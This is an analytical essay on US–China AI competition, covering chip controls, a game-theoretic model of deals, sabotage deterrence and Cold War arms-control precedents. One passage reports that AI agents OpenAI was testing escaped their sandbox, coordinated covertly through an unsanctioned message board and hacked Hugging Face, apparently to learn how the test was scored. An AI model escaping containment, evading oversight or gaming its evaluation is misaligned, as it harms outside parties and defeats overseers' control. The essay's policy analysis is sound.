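Chinese laboratories have worked around American chip controls partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The rented chips were decisive for Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The laboratories have also used distillation, training a model on answers from a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that distillation could undercut the chip controls. In September, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

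Both methods became harder to use in the autumn. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, an overseas data centre needs licensed chips to offer Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at blocking distillation.

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the blocks on distillation helped delay it, and the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. It has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tencent has also delayed its next model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow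 more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

Much of this comes from unnamed insiders, and companies that want the rule relaxed have reason to stress the damage. DeepSeek's researchers thought that losing distillation altogether would increase their lag to nine months. China has been that far behind before, since Epoch AI's range for the lag goes up to fourteen months. The restrictions may undo much of the progress China made in 2026, but they would not stop it from competing.

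Chinese leaders rarely discuss their chances in public, so the evidence on what they think is indirect. The state press is confident. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the party newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that American restrictions will not halt China's progress. Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models about three times its size. Bessent said that because China is trying to build its own chips, Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s they are allowed to buy. If the Chinese government expected to lose the AI race, it would probably buy as many H200s as it could.

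China also has reason to think it is doing well if it judges the race by how widely its models are used. Its companies release many of their models openly and charge less for them. In the month to early October, developers used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash more than any other model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American strategy of building the most advanced models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, any of which might produce the next surprise. If Washington judges the race by capability instead, both governments can believe they are winning.

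Most of China's losses come from American policy rather than from the danger of the models. Beijing could want the restrictions lifted, or its own chips sooner, without wanting any limit on frontier AI.

### A worked illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers can show how beliefs about winning and beliefs about danger combine. Suppose each government values winning the race at +100, losing it at −100, a catastrophe that hits both countries at −1,000, and a deal that ends the race at +20.

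A government that sees an 80% chance of winning expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or +60, from a race that avoids catastrophe. If the race has a chance *c* of ending in catastrophe, its value falls to 60 × (1 − *c*) − 1,000 × *c*. Racing is then worth about +28 at a 3% chance of catastrophe, which is better than the deal, but about +18 at 4%, which is worse. The government should therefore prefer the deal only if it puts the chance of catastrophe at about 4% or more.

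| What a government believes | Value of racing without catastrophe | Value of the deal | It prefers the deal if the chance of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning | +60 | +20 | about 4% |
| 70% chance of winning | +40 | +20 | about 2% |
| 50% chance of winning | 0 | +20 | no danger needed |
| 20% chance of winning, and the deal freezes the gap | −60 | −70 | about 1% |

If both governments think they have a 70% chance of winning, at least one of them is wrong. Each will still refuse the deal unless it thinks the chance of catastrophe is more than 2%. If both thought their chances of winning were equal, they would accept the deal even if they saw no risk of catastrophe.

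A government that expects to lose the race would welcome a deal worth +20 at any level of danger. But a deal that stops both countries where they stand could leave that government behind for good. If it values that outcome at −70, slightly worse than racing on, it would accept the deal only if it believed the danger was greater than 1%.

Before they can make a deal, both governments must see enough danger in the race to prefer one, and the more confident a government is of winning, the more danger it will tolerate. Suppose both put the danger at 3%, but Washington gives itself an 80% chance of winning and Beijing gives itself 70%. Beijing would prefer the deal and Washington would not. Restrictions that hold China back can therefore make a deal less likely by making Washington more confident. If they raised its confidence from 70% to 80%, the danger it would tolerate before bargaining would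 double.

The biggest omission from this calculation is cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other side will secretly break the deal and win. The deal is then worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100, or −10. The threshold rises from 4% to about 7% for a government with an 80% chance of winning, and from 2% to about 5% for one with a 70% chance.

Each government would also be tempted to cheat. If it were sure that cheating in secret would win the race, and the danger were the same as in an open race, it would do better by cheating as long as the danger was below about 7%. So if each government puts its own chance of winning at 70% and the danger at between 2% and 7%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers the deal to the race but would do even better by breaking it. Above 7%, each would keep the deal as long as it expected the other to do the same.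 Neither would ever stop alone, because it would lose the race and still face the danger. The race would therefore be Zartman's game of chicken only if one side's restraint made the world much safer even when the other kept racing.

The calculation also treats the danger as fixed, although a slower or more careful race would be less dangerous. It leaves out every outcome between victory and defeat. In practice, the decision can depend on whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 5%. Nobody knows how to measure that, so a leader who wants to keep racing can always choose the lower number.

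### Threats of sabotage

A government might also give up hope of winning because it expects its rival to wreck its best AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

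Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a crash American programme to build superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation. They reason that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence is in danger if the rival loses control of the system, and faces an opponent with an overwhelming advantage if the rival keeps control. It has reason to act in either case, so it will disable the project before it succeeds. The attack might begin with covert sabotage and go on to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, the bombing of data centres. Once each state expects this, neither has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

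If both leaders believed this, the race would be a stalemate even if one country were well ahead. In the illustration, a government whose project was certain to be wrecked could not win the +100, so the deal would look better than racing at any level of danger.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence of this kind works only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it. Both conditions are doubtful. A missile test is visible from space, but a laboratory could make a decisive improvement in software inside a data centre that looks unchanged. The paper's precedents for sabotage include the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, but in those cases the attackers were already at war with the target or much stronger than it, which is not true of the United States and China.

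*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable, because under mutual deterrence both countries slow down. But it warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible, which would leave only missile strikes and make the situation dangerously unstable. Companies have good reasons to improve that security anyway, since it also keeps out spies and criminals.

Uncertainty makes this worse because neither government would know exactly when the other was about to reach a decisive lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this could lead one of them to attack too early. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to such a lead, it might move against Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips are made. Each government would also have to decide when the other's research had gone too far, and its rival might not know where that limit was, whereas in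 nuclear deterrence each side usually knows whether the other has attacked.

There is little evidence that this stalemate already exists. Neither government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, and American companies are building as if nobody would stop them. If Trump thinks that whoever wins AI wins, he can hardly expect China to sabotage the winning project. MAIM is better understood as a forecast of how the two governments might behave if one of them came close to superintelligence. They would then have urgent questions to discuss, such as which projects would provoke an attack and how to show that a data centre was not running such a project.

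### Cooperation without a stalemate

Some people think the two governments can work together without first reaching a painful deadlock, because both would gain from cooperating. Zartman called this kind of shared incentive a mutually enticing opportunity and found few examples. The German Marshall Fund's article advised low expectations for the September summit, but recommended that the leaders start building the channels they would need once the risks became harder to ignore.

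The two governments have behaved more or less this way. Bessent said the November understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race would not affect it. The incident channel is similar, since each country could warn the other about an accident while still trying to win.

The illustration gives the same result. If such a channel lowered the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point and changed nothing else, it would be worth about five points to each government, whether that government expected to win or lose the race, so neither would need to be in a stalemate to accept it.

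This argument works for agreements that don't restrict the race. A binding limit on frontier models would require the leader to give up some of its chance of winning, and a small shared gain might not make up for that. Limited cooperation could even make the larger deal less attractive. A government that had an 80% chance of winning and put the danger at 4% would prefer the deal, but if the channel cut the danger to 3.5%, it would prefer to race. The channel makes the race safer whether or not a deal follows, so this isn't a reason to refuse it. But small agreements won't necessarily lead to larger ones.

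The Cairo Review essay goes further and argues that neither side can win the race and that it is already hurting both. It estimates that the restrictions have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that China retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals. But the essay dates from mid-2025, when DeepSeek's success made the chip controls look like a failure. The delays of November 2026 suggest that the controls are more effective than they looked then, at least for now. Now that Z.AI has missed the planned date for its next flagship model, American officials are unlikely to be persuaded that neither side can win.

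### How much of the definition is met

The American belief in winning is the biggest weakness in the case for ripeness. Bessent and Trump describe the lead as protection, and no senior official appears to have said that it can't last or would be useless. Measurements of the lead give more reason to doubt its value or durability than the speeches do. A lead of a few months might matter little, because China could have an equivalent model before the United States had done much with its own. But it could matter a great deal if AI greatly speeds up the development of the next generation of AI.

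China is more obviously hurting, but its leaders seem to blame the restrictions and still expect to catch up. In Pruitt's terms, Beijing has some motivation to talk, but mainly about chips. Xi has said more than Trump about keeping AI under human control, but he has not said that the danger outweighs what China could gain by continuing the race.

The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, which is some evidence that they could find a way out of the race. But these are small agreements, and neither government has publicly asked what limits the other would accept on its most advanced models, so the evidence doesn't extend to a binding agreement.

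A closer race would not necessarily make the conflict ripe for negotiation. When Kimi K3 appeared to wipe out much of the American lead in July, parts of the Trump administration revived the idea of banning Chinese models, according to Global Times. In November the US government cut back China's access to chips abroad. In both cases Washington tried to restore its lead, as Zartman would expect of a party that still thinks it can escape a deadlock. Unless the leaders come to see the danger differently, China's next success could well lead to more restrictions instead of an offer to negotiate.

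## Crises and warning incidents as triggers

A frightening event can change how leaders see a danger, and the usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But diplomats had been negotiating over a test ban for years before the crisis and had proposed a direct link between leaders some months before it, so an AI agreement may not have to wait for a disaster to start serious talks. Another Cold War shock, two years before the missile crisis, had wrecked talks that were close to success.

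### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that Moscow remove the missiles. After almost two weeks in which either side could have started a nuclear war, Nikita Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw them. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to take American missiles out of Turkey.

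The two leaders turned to arms control the same day. According to the Office of the Historian's *239. Editorial Note*, Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to continue exchanging views on banning nuclear weapons and general disarmament. Kennedy answered that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger", and gave priority to a nuclear test ban and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Khrushchev later explained his retreat to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and campaigner against nuclear tests. As Cousins recalled in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Khrushchev said that others around him had worried less about the country's destruction than about the Chinese calling them weak. He asked what good it would have done him, in the last hour of his life, to know that Soviet honour was intact while both countries lay in ruins. Khrushchev had an interest in making the retreat sound wise,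 but he was also admitting that he had expected to lose everything if he held out.

Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Pope John XXIII asked Cousins to visit Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and Kennedy then asked him to tell Khrushchev that Washington wanted peaceful relations and a test ban. In December 1962 Khrushchev talked to Cousins for more than three hours and said he would meet Kennedy "more than halfway". Five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter on the test ban.

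By spring 1963 the talks had stalled over inspections, and Khrushchev felt Kennedy had misled him. Kennedy sent Cousins back in April. After six hours with Cousins, Khrushchev accepted that there had been an honest misunderstanding, but said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins urged Kennedy to make it in a speech offering the Russians an end to the Cold War, and drafted a version for Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen.

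In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said that total war made no sense, asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and announced that he was halting American nuclear tests in the atmosphere and sending negotiators to Moscow. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt" (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline agreement ten days after the speech, and the three nuclear powers in the talks signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

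### What earlier talks had prepared

The ideas behind both agreements predated the crisis. The history printed with the hotline *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) shows that the United States had proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, six months before the crisis. The Soviet Union made a similar proposal in July, but only as part of a programme for complete disarmament. In December the United States proposed the link again, in a list of measures that the two sides could adopt individually or as a group.

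The Cuban Missile Crisis had shown Washington and Moscow why they needed a hotline. Diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his acceptance of Kennedy's terms read out on Radio Moscow to save time. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls it no coincidence that the hotline agreement followed within months. The crisis seems to have led Moscow to accept the hotline as a separate measure, after previously tying it to a much larger plan.

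The effect of the Cuban missile crisis on the test ban is harder to isolate. Burr and Montford write that the United States had suggested a ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected the idea out of hand until late spring 1963, more than six months after the crisis. The crisis made both leaders keener on a treaty, but it did not settle their dispute over inspections for underground tests, and they reached agreement only by leaving those tests out.

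China also mattered. The Soviet Union was falling out with it, and Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing. Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, finds considerable evidence that Kennedy persisted against opposition in Congress because he feared a Chinese bomb. But that fear predated the Cuban missile crisis. In August 1962 the American secretary of state had asked Moscow to work with him against the spread of nuclear weapons, without success. Most likely, the crisis made both leaders willing to take political risks for proposals their diplomats had already written, and China gave them a further reason to do so.

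The nuclear test ban talks came about partly because of an accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about twice as powerful as its designers expected. The fallout reached 236 Marshall Islanders, more than two dozen Americans and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. People around the world called for an end to testing, while the US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests were harming anyone's health. Formal negotiations began in October 1958, four and a half years after the accident.

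The nuclear test ban negotiations had almost produced a treaty by the spring of 1960, without a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. The missile talks proposed in 1967 did not follow a fresh crisis between the superpowers. Leaders can therefore negotiate seriously without a recent scare, though they may take longer to begin.

### The U-2 and the Paris summit

American, British and Soviet negotiators had by then agreed on the outline of a ban on all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. According to Burr and Montford, the negotiators left their leaders to decide how many inspections each country would allow and how long the suspension would last. The leaders were due to meet in Paris in mid-May 1960.

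On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union. The Office of the Historian's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* recounts what followed. American officials, who assumed the pilot was dead, said that a weather plane had strayed off course after its oxygen supply failed. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive and in custody. Khrushchev would have gone ahead with the summit if President Eisenhower had denied knowing about the flights and apologised. Instead, Eisenhower took responsibility for the flights on 11 May and defended them as necessary.

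Soviet radar had been tracking U-2 flights since 1956, but Khrushchev had kept quiet because complaining would have revealed that he could not stop them. In May 1960 the flights became public, and an American president said they were justified. The Soviet Union was in no more danger than it had been in April, but if Khrushchev had not responded, he would have seemed to accept the flights.

*Khrushchev and Eisenhower* (1960) contains both leaders' speeches at the Paris summit. Khrushchev demanded that the United States condemn the U-2 flights, renounce them and punish those responsible. He said he could not negotiate under the threat of such flights, even on "questions which are already ripe", and suggested meeting again in six to eight months, by which time the Americans would have elected a new president. Eisenhower replied that he had suspended the flights and would not resume them, and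 offered separate talks between the two countries while the conference went on. But he would not apologise, and the Soviet delegation left. CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960) reports that Khrushchev also withdrew an invitation for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union.

Wheeler writes that Khrushchev orchestrated the summit's collapse, so he may have welcomed a way out of a meeting he no longer expected much from. Either way, the damage lasted, and the test-ban negotiators achieved little in another 68 sessions that year.

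### Why one shock opened talks and the other closed them

| | U-2, May 1960 | Cuba, October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Moscow had caught Washington spying and then lying about it | Each side blamed the other, but both made concessions to end the crisis |
| Exposure | Mainly the Soviet Union, whose airspace the plane had entered | Both countries, since a war would have devastated each of them |
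| Proposal | A nearly complete test-ban treaty | A limited test ban and a hotline, both on paper but not agreed |
| What it would cost a leader to keep talking | Khrushchev would have had to overlook a public insult | Each leader could present talks as building on a settlement |

The proposal was closer to completion in 1960, so having a text ready cannot be enough. Blame probably did more harm than anything else in Paris. Once the Soviet public had seen the wreckage and heard Eisenhower's defence, the talks became a test of whether Khrushchev would stand up for his country. Khrushchev was also humiliated in 1962, because the American promise about Turkey was secret and he seemed to have backed down for little. But he had seen how close he was to nuclear war, and this evidently mattered more to him than the embarrassment.

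Two cases cannot show how much each factor matters on its own, but the 1954 accident provides some further evidence. The blame fell entirely on the United States, and talks still followed, though slowly, after years of public pressure and after scientists had worked out how to detect tests. An accident that embarrasses one government may therefore still lead to an agreement if people learn from it about a danger they all share, but probably not while the embarrassment is fresh.

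### Claude Mythos and the May 2026 agreement to talk

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revived talks to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. The model had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from the public but gave selected organisations access, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything as capable. Five weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold talks on AI.

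American statements are consistent with the idea that concern about AI attacks prompted the talks. Singer, writing on the eve of the summit, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. Bessent also announced the talks, and his stated purpose, keeping models capable of such attacks away from non-state actors, matched the warning. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon, at which point securing American companies would no longer be enough.

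Mythos may not have caused the agreement, though. In November 2025, Trump had already accepted Xi's invitation to Beijing, so the two would have met anyway. Kimmel suspects that both governments may want AI talks partly to give their presidents something to announce. Singer also credits the gradual growth of Chinese work on AI safety since the failed Geneva meeting of 2024. China's foreign ministry had not mentioned non-state actors when it confirmed the talks.

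Mythos probably explains why Washington wanted the talks and what it wanted to discuss. It explains less well why Beijing agreed, unless Chinese officials were worried about being left out. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Project Glasswing had expanded to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks and power companies could suffer the same kind of attack as American ones but could not use Mythos to prepare. Officials in Beijing might reasonably have been more worried about American hackers than about terrorists.

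The US government then sharpened the division. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive requests about hacking and biology. Three days later Washington ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but, as of mid-July, allowed only approved American users to use the more capable Mythos 5. Although the order applied to foreigners in general, not only to the Chinese, Washington had responded to a danger it shared with China by treating the model as an American asset to protect. The first session of the talks took place ten weeks after the date by which Bessent had said it would, although there is no public evidence that the order caused the delay.

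### The break-in at Hugging Face

Mythos was a demonstration, and nobody was hurt, but a real incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

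This incident was a small version of the loss of control that both governments say they fear. As in the 1954 bomb test, a developer misjudged its own experiment and outsiders suffered. No government had ordered the experiment, so neither Washington nor Beijing had to defend it.

The White House said it was monitoring the situation, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. There is no public sign that it contacted Beijing. American officials were in a separate dispute with China that week. On 21 July, as OpenAI's part in the break-in was becoming public, Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused the Chinese company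 Moonshot of stealing from Fable to build its Kimi K3 model.

The Chinese press was more interested in the break-in, largely because Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate it. Leading American models had refused to help analyse the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). Some headlines exaggerated the model's role, such as *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026). *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that Hugging Face's own staff contained the hack and used the model later, in the investigation.

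In the state newspaper Global Times, one Chinese expert said the episode exposed flaws in America's closed approach to AI, and another said the two countries could work together on monitoring and responding to risks (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*). The foreign ministry spokesman quoted in the article was answering the accusation against Moonshot and did not address the break-in. According to EconoTimes, China's Science and Technology Daily published a more technical report on 29 August about how to spot dangerous behaviour when agents work together. American engineers would draw the same sort of lesson, but a newspaper article does not establish the Chinese government's position.

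Bessent came closest to treating such incidents as a shared problem when he proposed the incident channel in September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he kept chip controls out of the proposal. The break-in was an obvious example of an incident the channel might handle, though he may equally have been thinking of Mythos or the banks.

After a series of hacks by AI agents, however, President Trump and his officials used the fear of Chinese dominance to argue for fewer rules (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). Trump said that slowing down would help China catch up (Associated Press, 2026, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*). The incidents of 2026 have helped to produce a dialogue and the promise of a warning channel, but neither president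 has responded by proposing limits on frontier models. The break-in did not make either president feel that his country might not survive the week, as the American and Soviet leaders had reason to think in October 1962.

### Preparing before the next shock

If leaders are willing to act for only a short time, it helps to have a proposal ready for them to sign. The hotline agreement came eight months after the crisis ended, and its negotiators already had the idea to work from. Several people have tried to prepare similar proposals for AI. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a dedicated line for urgent warnings, for instance when criminals steal a frontier model or an AI system attacks infrastructure in several countries. It finds that the existing lines between Washington and Beijing lack speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience.

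The events of 1962 suggest two ways to improve such proposals. The first is to make the parts separable, as the Americans did that December, so that a frightened government can accept one measure without the whole system. The second is to have both sides write them. Moscow had proposed its own version of the communications link before the crisis, so agreeing to one afterwards did not mean giving in to an American idea. Plan A is a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel warns that China might see proposals of that kind as a covert attempt to contain it. A text written by Americans and available only in English could make a crisis worse if Washington presented it while Beijing was looking for someone to blame.

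As a smaller first step, Kimmel wants officials to tell each other about incidents they have seen and what they learned, and to ask companies and scientists for advice before the talks. He thinks Washington should request public comments on AI, as it did on its new trade board with China, and ask which early signs of danger to watch for in open models. These steps would be useful even if no crisis followed.

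An AI catastrophe might not lead to an agreement, because it could leave no time to negotiate. Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to settle the Cuban missile crisis and months to write the agreements that followed. In a scenario published in Lawfare, China learns that an advanced AI system in a third country is gathering money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The US and Chinese governments "may have only minutes" to act together. In that time officials could carry out a plan they had already agreed on, but could not write one. If they could not stop the system, they would also have no calm period afterwards in which to negotiate.

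This counts against waiting for a disaster but not against preparing for one. A warning has to be serious enough to change leaders' minds and limited enough that they survive to act on it, and nobody can ensure that an AI incident will be both. The Hugging Face incident was evidently too small to change their minds. A larger one might come next, or there might be no further warning.

A country might also blame a disaster on its rival. Suppose an American company's agent escaped and shut down payments at several Chinese banks. Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers, and the company might need days to work out what its agent had done. OpenAI was still investigating when it took responsibility for the July break-in. If Washington denied everything in the meantime and then had to correct itself, it would repeat the mistake of the invented weather flight. Chinese leaders would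 find it hard to negotiate with a government that seemed to have attacked them and lied about it. The same would be true if a Chinese agent disrupted American banks.

A warning line is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a crisis line between the two countries. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said afterwards that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The US secretary of state had already postponed a visit to Beijing because of the balloon. As in 1960, a surveillance craft had embarrassed the country that sent it and disrupted a planned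 meeting. The dispute over blame also kept the two defence chiefs from talking during the crisis.

The Soviet-American line worked better. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, and the two governments used it again in 1973. It may have worked better partly because it carried written messages, and because the 1963 memorandum obliged each government to keep the line running and promptly deliver incoming messages to its leader. A government could therefore receive a warning without first agreeing to talk, which is easier for an angry leader than answering a telephone call. Washington and Beijing could write the same duties into the agreement for their AI channel and add a deadline for acknowledging each message. It would also help to send routine messages through the channel, so that it is already in use before a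 crisis.

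## Unequal positions and linkage to chips, trade and Taiwan

A government can warn its rival about an accident without falling behind, but a limit on frontier models is harder to accept because it could determine which country stays ahead for as long as it lasts. The weaker country may fear losing its chance to catch up, while the stronger one has to decide how much of its advantage to give up for a deal. Either may also hold out for something else it wants, such as chips, lower tariffs or concessions over Taiwan. The two sides were also unequal in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, tried to negotiate controls on them with the Soviet Union.

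### The Baruch Plan

According to Wheeler, American officials' starting assumptions in autumn 1945 included that other countries would build the bomb and that nobody could defend against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed forces, warned President Truman against disarming alone but urged him to seek international controls quickly. It made sense to trade the American lead early if it was going to disappear anyway.

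Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States on a new United Nations commission, presented the American offer on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, beginning with the raw materials. It would license and inspect the rest, and do its own research so that it could recognise misuse. The Security Council would deal with violations, and no country could use its veto to protect a violator.

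Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the controls were working and the penalties were in place. This order was deliberate, since the report on which he based the plan required that a country such as the United States still be "in a relatively secure position" if the scheme collapsed.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons, stop making them immediately and destroy their stocks, and then work out a framework for control.

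Each proposal was safe for the country that made it if the process stopped halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union could by then have opened its mines and laboratories to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without any means of knowing whether Soviet scientists were building some. Baruch's request that Stalin give up his veto made agreement even harder. Stalin had warmed to the idea of a commission after the Americans and British agreed that it would report to the Security Council, where he could block any decision.

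On 30 December 1946, after more than a hundred meetings, the commission approved the American proposal by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. By early 1947 the Truman administration was continuing the talks for public effect and did not expect results. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

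Changing the order of the plan's steps might not have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in 1945 and may have wanted one whatever the terms. Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, had advised Truman to approach Moscow directly before going to the United Nations, but nobody can know whether that would have gone better. Still, even a Soviet leader who sincerely wanted controls would have had good reason to refuse the ones in the plan.

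A similar plan for AI would ask Chinese laboratories to admit inspectors and stop training larger models, while American companies kept the strongest models until the inspections had proved reliable. Washington would consider this prudent, but Beijing would think it let the United States keep its lead while learning what China's laboratories were doing.

### Whether rivals must be equal first

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969, when the Soviet Union had about as many land-based missiles as the United States. It had been well behind when President Johnson proposed talks in January 1967. This timing suggests that rivals negotiate limits only once they are roughly equal, but Soviet thinking about missile defences also changed in those years, so SALT can't show which change mattered more.

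The equality was also only approximate. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers, while the United States kept its lead in warheads. Each government could tell its critics that it was ahead in something. This did not satisfy American critics, and Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

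Other agreements show that countries in unequal positions can reach a deal.

| Agreement | Who was behind | Effect on the gap | What the weaker side got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan | Fixed it at 315,000 tons of large warships for Japan and 525,000 each for Britain and the United States | No new American or British fortifications across much of the western Pacific |
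| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The Soviet Union | Left room to catch up through underground tests | Better relations with Washington and a way to isolate China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States without nuclear weapons | Fixed it | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | The United States, in missiles of this range | Removed it, by banning them on both sides | The Soviet Union scrapped 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 |

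The two sides therefore don't need to be equal, but the weaker one has to prefer the deal to continuing the race. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because it could not outbuild a much richer country. But a government that signs because it is weak may leave once it is stronger. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

The formula for a limit can matter as much as the starting positions, and a negotiator could call each of the formulas below equal treatment. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power for training models and Chinese companies have 20. Freezing or halving both totals keeps the ratio at five to one. Taking ten units from each raises it to nine to one. A common ceiling of 120 would let China catch up completely, while the United States could add only a fifth to what it has.

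If both countries agreed not to train models above a certain level of capability, the rule would restrain American companies first, because they would reach that level first. Beijing might therefore find the limit attractive, while Washington would not. A requirement to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons would affect the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities much less, so they could accept it more easily.

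It is also unclear what the two countries would have to be equal in. The United States leads by years in chips and by months in models. But Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index as putting China ahead in patents, publications, robotics and energy infrastructure, while private investment in AI is about 23 times higher in the United States. Negotiators could perhaps balance different kinds of advantage, as they did with missiles and warheads in 1972, but nobody has agreed on how to count them.

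Bessent has said that the United States can discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". China refuses to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons while it is behind. If both governments applied their own rule to AI, they could never negotiate limits, because the United States would have to be ahead and China could not be behind. A dialogue avoids this problem because it doesn't lock in either country's position, which may be one reason Beijing agreed to it.

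### China's record in nuclear talks

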